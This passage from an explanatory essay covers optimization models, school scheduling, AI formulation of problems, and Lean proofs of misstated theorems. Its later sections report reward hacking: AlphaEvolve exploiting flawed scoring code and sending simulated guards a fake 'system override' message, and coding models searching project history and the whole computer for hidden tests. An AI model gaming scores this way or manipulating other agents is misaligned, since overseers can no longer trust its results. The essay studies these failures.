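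Some of this extra cost served goals outside the model. Britain built many gas power stations in the 1990s, while the optimum had more coal and nuclear power. The regulator wanted new companies to compete with the dominant generators. It let regional suppliers pass the cost of gas power on to customers, despite evidence that the new stations could be more expensive than those they replaced. Later, climate policy paid for renewable power, which nothing in the model favoured.

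However, the solver also used data that nobody had at the time. It chose fewer gas stations partly because its data included the rise in gas prices after 2000, and it built less later because the data included the fall in demand after 2008. The gap of 9 to 23 percent therefore probably overstates what the country deliberately paid for other goals.

Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal plans for each set of data. From one set, she picked nine plans that differed as much as possible in their mix of power stations. One was dominated by coal, another had a second rush to gas, and several included wind power. The actual system's cost fell within the range of the near-optimal plans, but this was largely guaranteed because she had set the cost limit from the largest gap she found. She suggests using such plans to find the highest and lowest plausible amounts of each technology, since any one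 of them would match what happens only by luck.

### What a few percent can buy

Neumann and Brown computed 1,968 near-optimal versions of a future European electricity system for different emissions targets and cost limits. Their model used 100 regions and a year of weather and demand in two-hour steps. The cheapest system without fossil fuels cost €246 billion a year. The table shows what becomes possible in such a system at a slightly higher cost.

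| Extra cost allowed | One possible change |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 200 gigawatts more or less onshore wind |
| 1% | A third less solar power |
| 4% | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | No offshore wind |
| 10% | No solar power |

The model leaves out local opposition to wind turbines, but a government can use these results to decide whether avoiding that opposition is worth paying 4 percent more, or about €10 billion a year. The changes can't all be combined. Even with 10 percent more to spend, the system needs over 500 gigawatts of wind power, some hydrogen storage and some new transmission lines.

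With a 95 percent cut in emissions, any one country could also do without any one generation or storage technology, and Europe's total cost would stay within 5 percent of the minimum. That country's neighbors would have to make up the difference, so they might object.

Newer work suggests that some of this variety isn't very useful. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, studied investment plans for an industrial energy system in Germany with uncertain energy and carbon prices. They compared each plan's cost in every price scenario with the lowest possible cost had investors known that scenario in advance. The plan with the best worst case cost at most 2.2 percent more than this minimum in any scenario, while plans optimized for a single scenario cost up to 30.9 percent more in others.

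Allowing costs up to 3.5 percent above the lowest in every scenario gave a wide choice of plans. The range of possible capacities was on average about 60 percent as wide as with a 10 percent limit. But much of this range came from plans with surplus equipment that was hardly used.

Searching for different plans is itself optimization, and installed capacity is an imperfect measure of difference. When the search maximizes the capacity of one technology, idle equipment counts as much as equipment in use, so Neumann and Brown's upper limits on capacity may include some idle equipment. Their lower limits don't have this problem, because unused turbines, for example, would only add to the wind capacity being minimized.

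### Boston's start times

The MIT researchers whose bus project led to the company behind Louisville's routes also tried to change school start times in Boston. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes their routing software, which let the city remove 50 buses in 2017 without lengthening the average ride. They then used the software to help choose start times for all 125 public schools, balancing bus costs against aims such as later starts for teenagers.

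The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the reform on December 6, 2017. The district announced each school's new time the next day, according to the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*. The district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote.

The plan did well on the model's own measures. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman, reports that about 54 percent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the existing schedule, only 39 percent of white students, the best-served group, started in that window. The plan could also have saved up to \$15 million a year. But it would have changed 84 percent of start times and moved some schools from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition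 against it, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, opposed it because low-income families have less flexibility to adjust.

The district had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people in its consultation, but it hadn't made clear how the plan would change individual children's schedules. Parents who supported later starts for teenagers had little reason to mention that a younger child couldn't start at 7:15, since nobody had shown them a schedule that required it.

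Goodman suggests a new run with more weight on stability might have won more support, although it would have made the schedule less fair. She also thinks too many families may have found the change unacceptable however the district explained it. A survey of Boston parents partly supports this. Bertsimas and colleagues found that parents disagreed about the best start time even within a single school, and that a slight increase in overall satisfaction was expensive.

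### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with its own start times. The researchers used a much simpler estimate of bus costs than in Boston, according to an article by the business school UVA Darden. With it, they could produce a schedule in tens of seconds, while Boston's calculation took 30 minutes. They narrowed the options to a few thousand good schedules and put these into a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes to add constraints and see the best schedules that remained.

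The district chose a schedule by April 2021. Delarue, Lian and Martin report in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that all 133 schools changed their times that year, and that the district saved over \$5 million a year on transport. The schedule also gave many nearby elementary schools the same finishing time so that teachers could attend training together.

The simpler estimate made the model less accurate about buses, but it let officials test their own ideas without waiting for a researcher to run each one. This was a good trade because an error of a few percent in bus costs matters much less than a missing requirement that makes the city abandon the schedule.

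The comparison with Boston doesn't show how much the spreadsheet contributed, because San Francisco also had other advantages. A new California law required later starts for middle and high schools by the fall of 2022, so the district couldn't keep the old times. Classes were online because of the pandemic, and families had to form new routines anyway when schools reopened.

Public approval of the result is also uncertain. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release, mentions a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff in which a majority approved. But *Surprise?* (2023), a Georgia Tech student poster on a survey about the new times, reports 6,304 responses. If both describe the same survey, the district may have asked nearly 28,000 people and received replies from fewer than a quarter of them.

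Average satisfaction on the poster was 3.26 out of 5. Parents who got their first choice of time averaged 4.09, and those who got their third choice averaged 1.84. African American respondents averaged 2.98, slightly below neutral. Adjusting for the mix of students in the district barely changed the overall average, but the adjustment can't correct for differences between respondents and similar people who didn't respond.

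In Boston's survey, schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. Letting people revise a model has the same weakness, because it adds only the concerns of those who take part. San Francisco's tool was for officials, who had to know what families needed or find out another way.

### How many plans people can compare

Nobody can read through thousands of schedules or power systems, so someone has to choose which plans to show. Neumann and Brown's main search had eight groups of investments, which gives 16 extremes if each group is minimized and maximized separately. Combining a high or low value for every group would give 256 cases, although many would break the cost limit. Even plans with very different power stations may be equally bad for the same villages.

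Adding constraints one at a time, as San Francisco's officials did, is easier than reading a long list of alternatives. People see a plan, notice what is wrong with it, and exclude every plan with that fault. This can reveal requirements nobody would have thought to specify in advance, but only if the fault is visible. A parent can see that 7:15 is too early, but a bus schedule doesn't show whether its assumed loading times are realistic.

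Viens and colleagues give the example of a network of three connected points where the cheapest plan produces all the electricity at one generator. The usual simplified equations allow this plan, but it is impossible under the full physics of alternating current. A short list of alternatives helps because engineers can test each one in a more detailed simulation.

### Revising a model in conversation

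Officials using a spreadsheet can add only the kinds of constraints that its designers included. A language model could instead turn ordinary requests into changes to the problem. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested this on a small version of San Francisco's problem, with ten schools and three possible start times, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ schedules.

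A second language model played 436 simulated principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators who used the system. Each had hidden preferences about one school's start time, the largest number of students starting at once, and the average change from current times. Half spoke vaguely and half precisely. They held 3,488 conversations with four designs of the optimization agent, some of which were tested with several language models.

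With GPT-4.1 and the most structured design, the agent found a schedule that fully satisfied the simulated person in 65.1 percent of conversations. The success rate was 16.7 percent when the person could send only one message, and 26.3 percent when the person was also told to include everything relevant in that message. Many preferences came up only in response to a concrete schedule, as happened in Boston.

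The design of the agent also made a large difference:

| What the agent had | Best possible schedule found |
|---|---|
| Freedom to write its own code, with no background information | 31.4% |
| Code and a description of the problem | 50.2% |
| The same, with results shown as a readable schedule | 54.8% |
| Four fixed tools instead of free code | 65.1% |

With GPT-5, the first design improved to 44.7 percent, while the last stayed about the same at 63.3 percent. Language models have improved considerably since then, so the remaining gap may now be smaller.

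These results probably overstate how well such conversations would work with real people. A program told each simulated person whether a schedule was the best possible one for them, which a real parent wouldn't know. Success also depended on the quality of this feedback, falling from 76.1 percent when precise speakers received detailed feedback to 44 percent when vague speakers learned only whether a schedule was optimal.

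The simulated people also cared only about quantities that the most structured design already included. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent can learn through conversation how much someone cares about known goals, which is easier than finding a goal missing from the model. Each agent served one person at a time, so its best schedule for one principal could be bad for the other nine schools.

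In one conversation, an agent that wrote its own code suggested letting some schools have no start time. The simulated principal agreed to continue, and the agent changed the problem so that a preschool didn't need a start time. The principal saw only the conversation, so it couldn't notice the error in the code.

The four fixed tools prevented this kind of error because none of them could remove the rule that every school needs a start time. They could require or forbid a start time for a school, change the weights of the two overall goals, limit either goal, and undo earlier constraints. But they couldn't add a new kind of rule, such as a limit on how many schools may start earlier than before. An agent that can write its own code could add that rule, but someone would then have to check the code.

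## AI systems that write and solve formal problems

AI systems now formulate problems as well as solve them, so progress in AI could make both formal models more faithful and solutions more extreme. An agent that writes its own code can add a rule the planner forgot, but it can also formulate a different problem from the one the planner meant.

### From a written request to a model

A language model that formulates an optimization problem follows much the same steps as a human analyst. It reads the request, picks the decision variables, writes an objective and constraints, and turns them into code for a solver. If the code fails, it reads the error message and tries again.

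In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish syntactic errors, where the code doesn't run or the solver finds no feasible solution, from semantic errors, where the solver returns an answer to a different problem from the one requested. Syntactic errors are easy to notice. Common ones in *NLData2Opt* (2026), a benchmark that gives language models data along with the request, include missing semicolons and constraints with undeclared variables. Code with a semantic error still compiles, and the error shows up only as a wrong objective value.

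Some omitted constraints go undetected even when a test compares objective values. Suppose the snack bar also wants at most 100 grams of cabbage in a dish, and the language model leaves out this limit. At the original prices, the cheapest dish contains only 38 grams of cabbage, so the faulty model gives the correct dish at the correct cost and passes the test. If the price of cabbage then falls by half, the faulty model gives a dish with 182 grams of it. The correct model gives a dish with 100 grams, which gets the remaining fiber mostly from pickles.

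A missing constraint changes the objective value only if the faulty solution breaks it, so a good test needs problems in which many constraints are binding. RetailOpt-190 has such problems, with solutions that people checked by hand. It is also where language models do worst, according to the best reported results in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026):

| Benchmark | Number of problems | Kind of problem | Best accuracy |
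|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | Simple linear programs | 97.3% |
| MAMO-Complex | 211 | Harder linear programs | 85.8% |
| IndustryOR | 100 | Real industrial problems | 57% |
| RetailOpt-190 | 190 | Several constraints binding together | 31.1% |

These results come from specialized systems, and the newest general models may do better.

The scores are hard to interpret because most of the benchmarks contain errors. For *OptiMind* (2025), operations research faculty and PhD students spent a month checking test problems, going over each benchmark four times. They found errors in 50 percent of the problems in IndustryOR and 41 percent of those in OptMATH. Some problems lacked necessary data, had no feasible solution, or didn't make clear whether a quantity had to be a whole number. Others had a wrong reference answer. For *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), 11 experts searched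 for errors, with at least three confirming each one, and found similar causes.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* treats the reported scores as upper bounds. But a wrong reference answer can also make a score too low, because a system that formulates the problem correctly loses the point. The 57 percent score on IndustryOR may reflect errors in the benchmark as much as the systems' ability. These errors also show that people often get small problems wrong, even in answers they intend to publish, so a language model doesn't have to be perfect to improve on them.

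Better checks cover the formal model as well as its answer. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) scores the decision variables, constraints and objective separately, which would catch the missing cabbage limit. Zhou and colleagues train a reward model to tell faithful formulations from plausible wrong ones, then search for a formulation that it scores highly. This raised accuracy on complex problems by an average of 7.6 percent over the best earlier method. However, the search can exploit flaws in the reward model's scores, and language models can overoptimize reward models.

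All of these tests take the written request as the standard. A perfect translation of Dantzig's request would still have had no salt limit, because he didn't ask for one. A language model's training data includes enough about food for it to suggest a limit, and such suggestions may be one of its more useful contributions to a planner's work. A benchmark that compares objective values would count the suggestion as a mistake, since a binding salt limit changes the optimal value. The experiment with conversational agents for school schedules didn't test the ability to suggest missing constraints either.

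### Certain proofs of the wrong statement

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write a theorem's statement and its proof as code. Apart from rare bugs in Lean, a proof that passes its checker proves the statement as written. But the checker can't verify that the statement is what mathematicians had in mind.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

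$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \ge 3.$$

The Lean statement that no natural numbers satisfy $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it. A misstatement that is easier than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because a prover can succeed on it. When many AI systems try many formal statements, the successes will therefore include a disproportionate number of accidentally easy statements.

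Erdős problem 124 was one of these. Take several different whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, all at least 3, such that

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \ge 1.$$

The problem concerns sets of bases such as 3, 4 and 7, where subtracting 1 from each base and adding the reciprocals gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac16 = 1$. It asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once. In late November 2025, Harmonic's AI prover Aristotle proved in Lean that the answer is yes.

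The version it proved counts 1 as a power of every base, which makes the problem easy. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By an old result called Brown's criterion, sums of terms from such a list reach every whole number if each term is at most one more than the total of those before it. For any term $x$ and base $d$, the powers of $d$ below $x$ add up to $(d^m-1)/(d-1)$, where $d^m$ is the first power that isn't below $x$. This sum is at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$. Adding these sums over all the bases gives at least $x-1$, as the criterion requires.

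If 1 doesn't count, the list starts at 3, sums can't reach 1, 2, 5 or 6, and the argument fails. The question is then whether the gaps eventually stop, which is much harder to answer.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that before "everyone goes crazy", someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was correct. Boris Alexeev of Harmonic said he believed it was a faithful version of the conjecture on the Erdős Problems website, and even slightly stronger. But Erdős himself had left out a key hypothesis in two of the three papers where he stated the problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that nobody had noticed that the resulting weaker version followed from Brown's criterion until Alexeev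 ran Aristotle on it.

So the proof was valid and the translation into Lean was apparently faithful, but the source was wrong. Weeks later, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved a problem that didn't have this flaw. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) presents their proof and describes the problem as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI on its own.

### How people audit a statement

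In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them accompanied by Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

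An auditor has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this takes a minute. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's trusted library. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions its statement needs are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and one blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

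The author thinks the proof is by far the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This makes sense for a classification, because if a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The argument is weaker for errors that make an entry too broad, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

In a benchmark built from Erdős problems, Epoch AI states each conjecture in Lean and asks a model to prove either the conjecture or its negation. A model given the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem could then return the zeros as a disproof, and anyone reading it would see the mistake in the statement. Allowing disproofs does not expose a faulty statement that is true but too easy to prove.

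Physicists faced this difficulty with OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. An existence theorem establishes that there is something with a given list of properties. If the list is too short, something simpler may satisfy it. A theory in which particles never interact, for example, can meet many of the general requirements for a quantum field theory.

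A committee of five experts examined the proof. In an early November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean code matched the informal account. By November 25, Douglas and colleagues had found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee concluded that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, but people still have to check whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

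### AlphaEvolve's loopholes

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical constructions by evolving computer programs. A language model proposes changes to the better programs found so far, and scoring code written by the user runs each new program and rates its output. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on that answer for several, but it also exploited faults in the scoring code.

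In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to propose a mathematical function, and the code estimated certain integrals by sampling it. AlphaEvolve always ended up finding wildly irregular functions for which sampling gave misleading estimates, and these got impossibly high scores. The researchers say that next time they would allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which worked on related problems.

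Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain, given its number of connections. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, which were plotted as points on a graph of triangle density against connection density. The scoring code joined neighboring points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath. But between certain densities, the true minimum curves above those lines. For example, the minimum triangle density is 0 at a connection density of 1/2 and 2/9 at 2/3. Halfway between, the line joining these two points gives 11.1 percent, while the true minimum is 11.9 percent. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of this area as possible, and its score beat the proven optimum.

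The repair relied on the minimum never falling as connection density increases, and never rising more than three times as fast. The new code drew a flat line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of them. This area can't be smaller than the true one. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct answer.

Both faults were easy to spot because the scores were impossible. A loophole that gave a slightly better score on an open problem would be harder to recognize. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, rounding errors might make two nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch very far away. The researchers closed this loophole in advance by requiring every contact to lie inside a fixed cube.

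Two experiments let AlphaEvolve's programs send questions to other language models. In one, a guessing game, a cheap model was given a hidden function and had to answer simple questions about it without revealing it. AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model reveal the formula. The researchers then restricted answers to yes or no, which stopped the leak, but the model still often answered wrongly.

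In the other experiment, cheap models played three guards in a logic puzzle with a top prize of \$110. AlphaEvolve quickly found a perfect strategy, but it earned only \$83 on average because the guards misinterpreted its convoluted questions. Rewording them raised the average to \$94. AlphaEvolve then wrote that it would "attack the framework of the simulation itself", and earned \$110 every time with a message to the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth.

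In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for a measure of how bad a geometric singularity is that improves with every step of a procedure for removing the singularity. In early runs, AlphaEvolve used the number of certain surfaces created so far. This number effectively counts the steps, so it always changes in the right direction but contains no information about the singularity. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) accordingly gives mathematicians the job of designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

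Errors that lower scores can stay hidden longer than errors that raise them. AlphaEvolve also found a path for moving a large three-dimensional "sofa" through a corridor with two turns, and Georgiev and colleagues reported a guaranteed volume of 1.81, up from about 1.77 for the best earlier design. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) reran the same path and got guaranteed volumes of 1.76, 1.77 or 1.82, depending on how finely the code divided the space and the movement. It also found that if any step moved the sofa without rotating it, the code divided zero by zero and reported a volume of zero. A search for high scores would not favor paths that score zero, so this kind of bug rules out good solutions without producing a suspicious one.

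A strong search can also reveal mistakes in how its users stated a problem. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly when a certain inequality about polynomials holds, and used AlphaEvolve to look for counterexamples in all other cases. It didn't find them in every case they expected. A weak search might also have failed in some cases, but the pattern in the counterexamples AlphaEvolve did find showed the researchers that they had forgotten a condition, that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. As a result, they proposed two new inequalities, and another mathematician later proved both.

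### How often models exploit a faulty score

AI researchers say a system is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score by exploiting faults in how the score is measured. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often language models do this in tasks that require tools, for instance by using leaked answers or changing the task's constraints.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
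| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

The highest rate was 13.9 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares this with 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that training that rewards high scores can encourage exploits, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

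In this table, the models that completed the most tasks exploited them least. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found a similar pattern on hard science questions. According to its automated judge, 8.2 percent of the correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came from guessing the answer or a formula instead of deriving it, compared with 44.1 percent for the much weaker GPT-4.1. The judge misses some cases, so the true figures are probably higher.

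But shortcuts were far more common on harder questions. The overall rate was 2.2 percent on an easy set, 28.3 percent on competition problems and 37.4 percent on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The easy set was tested on a different group of models, which may explain part of the increase. So if people give stronger models harder work, the rate may stay high even though each new model would take fewer shortcuts on the old tasks.

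*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) tested recent coding models on difficult problems in software projects, after removing the obvious ways to find the answers. Nearly every model still looked for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then tried to recover deleted files from its internal storage, then scanned the whole computer for a newer copy or the hidden tests. The paper attributes this to habits from training environments where such searches had worked. It didn't test OpenAI's GPT models.

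None of these rates applies to AI in general. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling them because studies differ in what they count as an exploit and in how much of the scoring code a model can see. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of loophole in 21 text games and found that a model's behavior with one type didn't predict its behavior with another.

### Guaranteed safe AI

If provers can handle almost any formal statement, people could try to state what "safe" means and require a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems with three parts:

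- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car's good record over a million miles becomes less reliable if other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4 percent.

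The obvious objection is that the proof covers only what is in the specification and the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of breaking the specification is at most $\varepsilon$ in the world model, and that the real chance is at most $\delta$ higher. Let $\gamma$ be the chance of a harm that the specification doesn't mention. Then

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta + \gamma.$$

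A better verifier reduces only $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\gamma$ is one in a hundred, reducing $\varepsilon$ further achieves almost nothing. Both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ also depend on what the system does, so a stronger system may increase them by searching for the most profitable plan that passes verification. If the world model contained only perfectly straight columns, a verifier would have approved the column that carried exactly its design load.

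One reason Dalrymple and colleagues give for concern about AI is that it is hard to write a specification without leaving a large gap between it and what people intended. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and where possible a world model that overestimates the possible effects. A safety specification is also easier to write than a complete objective, since it can err on the side of caution. If it forbids too much, people lose some good plans, much as Stigler lost some cheaper diets by leaving foods off his list.

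Formal proof has advanced much faster since 2024 than this debate might have suggested. Anthropic has generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Audits of such proofs suggest that specification is now the bigger obstacle. Mathematicians have precise definitions of the objects in their theorems, yet they still need thousands of lines to state some theorems formally. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of harm to a person, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe harm and causation as hard to formalize in general. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow systems in well-understood environments, where engineers can list most of what could go wrong.

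### Whether AI systems report the faults they find

In several of the cases above, a strong system's output revealed a faulty specification. Aristotle's proof exposed an unnoticed omission in Erdős's papers, and AlphaEvolve's polynomials exposed a forgotten condition. In both cases, the system was only solving the formal problem as stated, and people worked out what was wrong after seeing an unexpected result.

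The guard puzzle is clearer evidence that a system can identify a fault. AlphaEvolve wrote in its reasoning that its strategy was sound and that the problem was the guards' ability to follow questions. It then used this weakness to manipulate the guards. Anyone who read its notes would have learned of the problem, but the score depended only on the money.

The low exploit rates of some models are encouraging, but a model that doesn't exploit a loophole may not report it either. So far, exploitation is better documented than reporting, and it seems most common on the difficult tasks whose results are hardest for people to check.

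Part of the reason may be that many tasks give the system no way to report a flaw in the problem. A program in AlphaEvolve returns a construction and receives a score, so it can't report that the scoring code is wrong. Epoch AI's format partly allows this, because a model can earn credit by disproving a badly stated conjecture. An optimization system could similarly return its solution with a short list of constraints that may be missing, which a planner could judge much faster than a schedule for a whole city.
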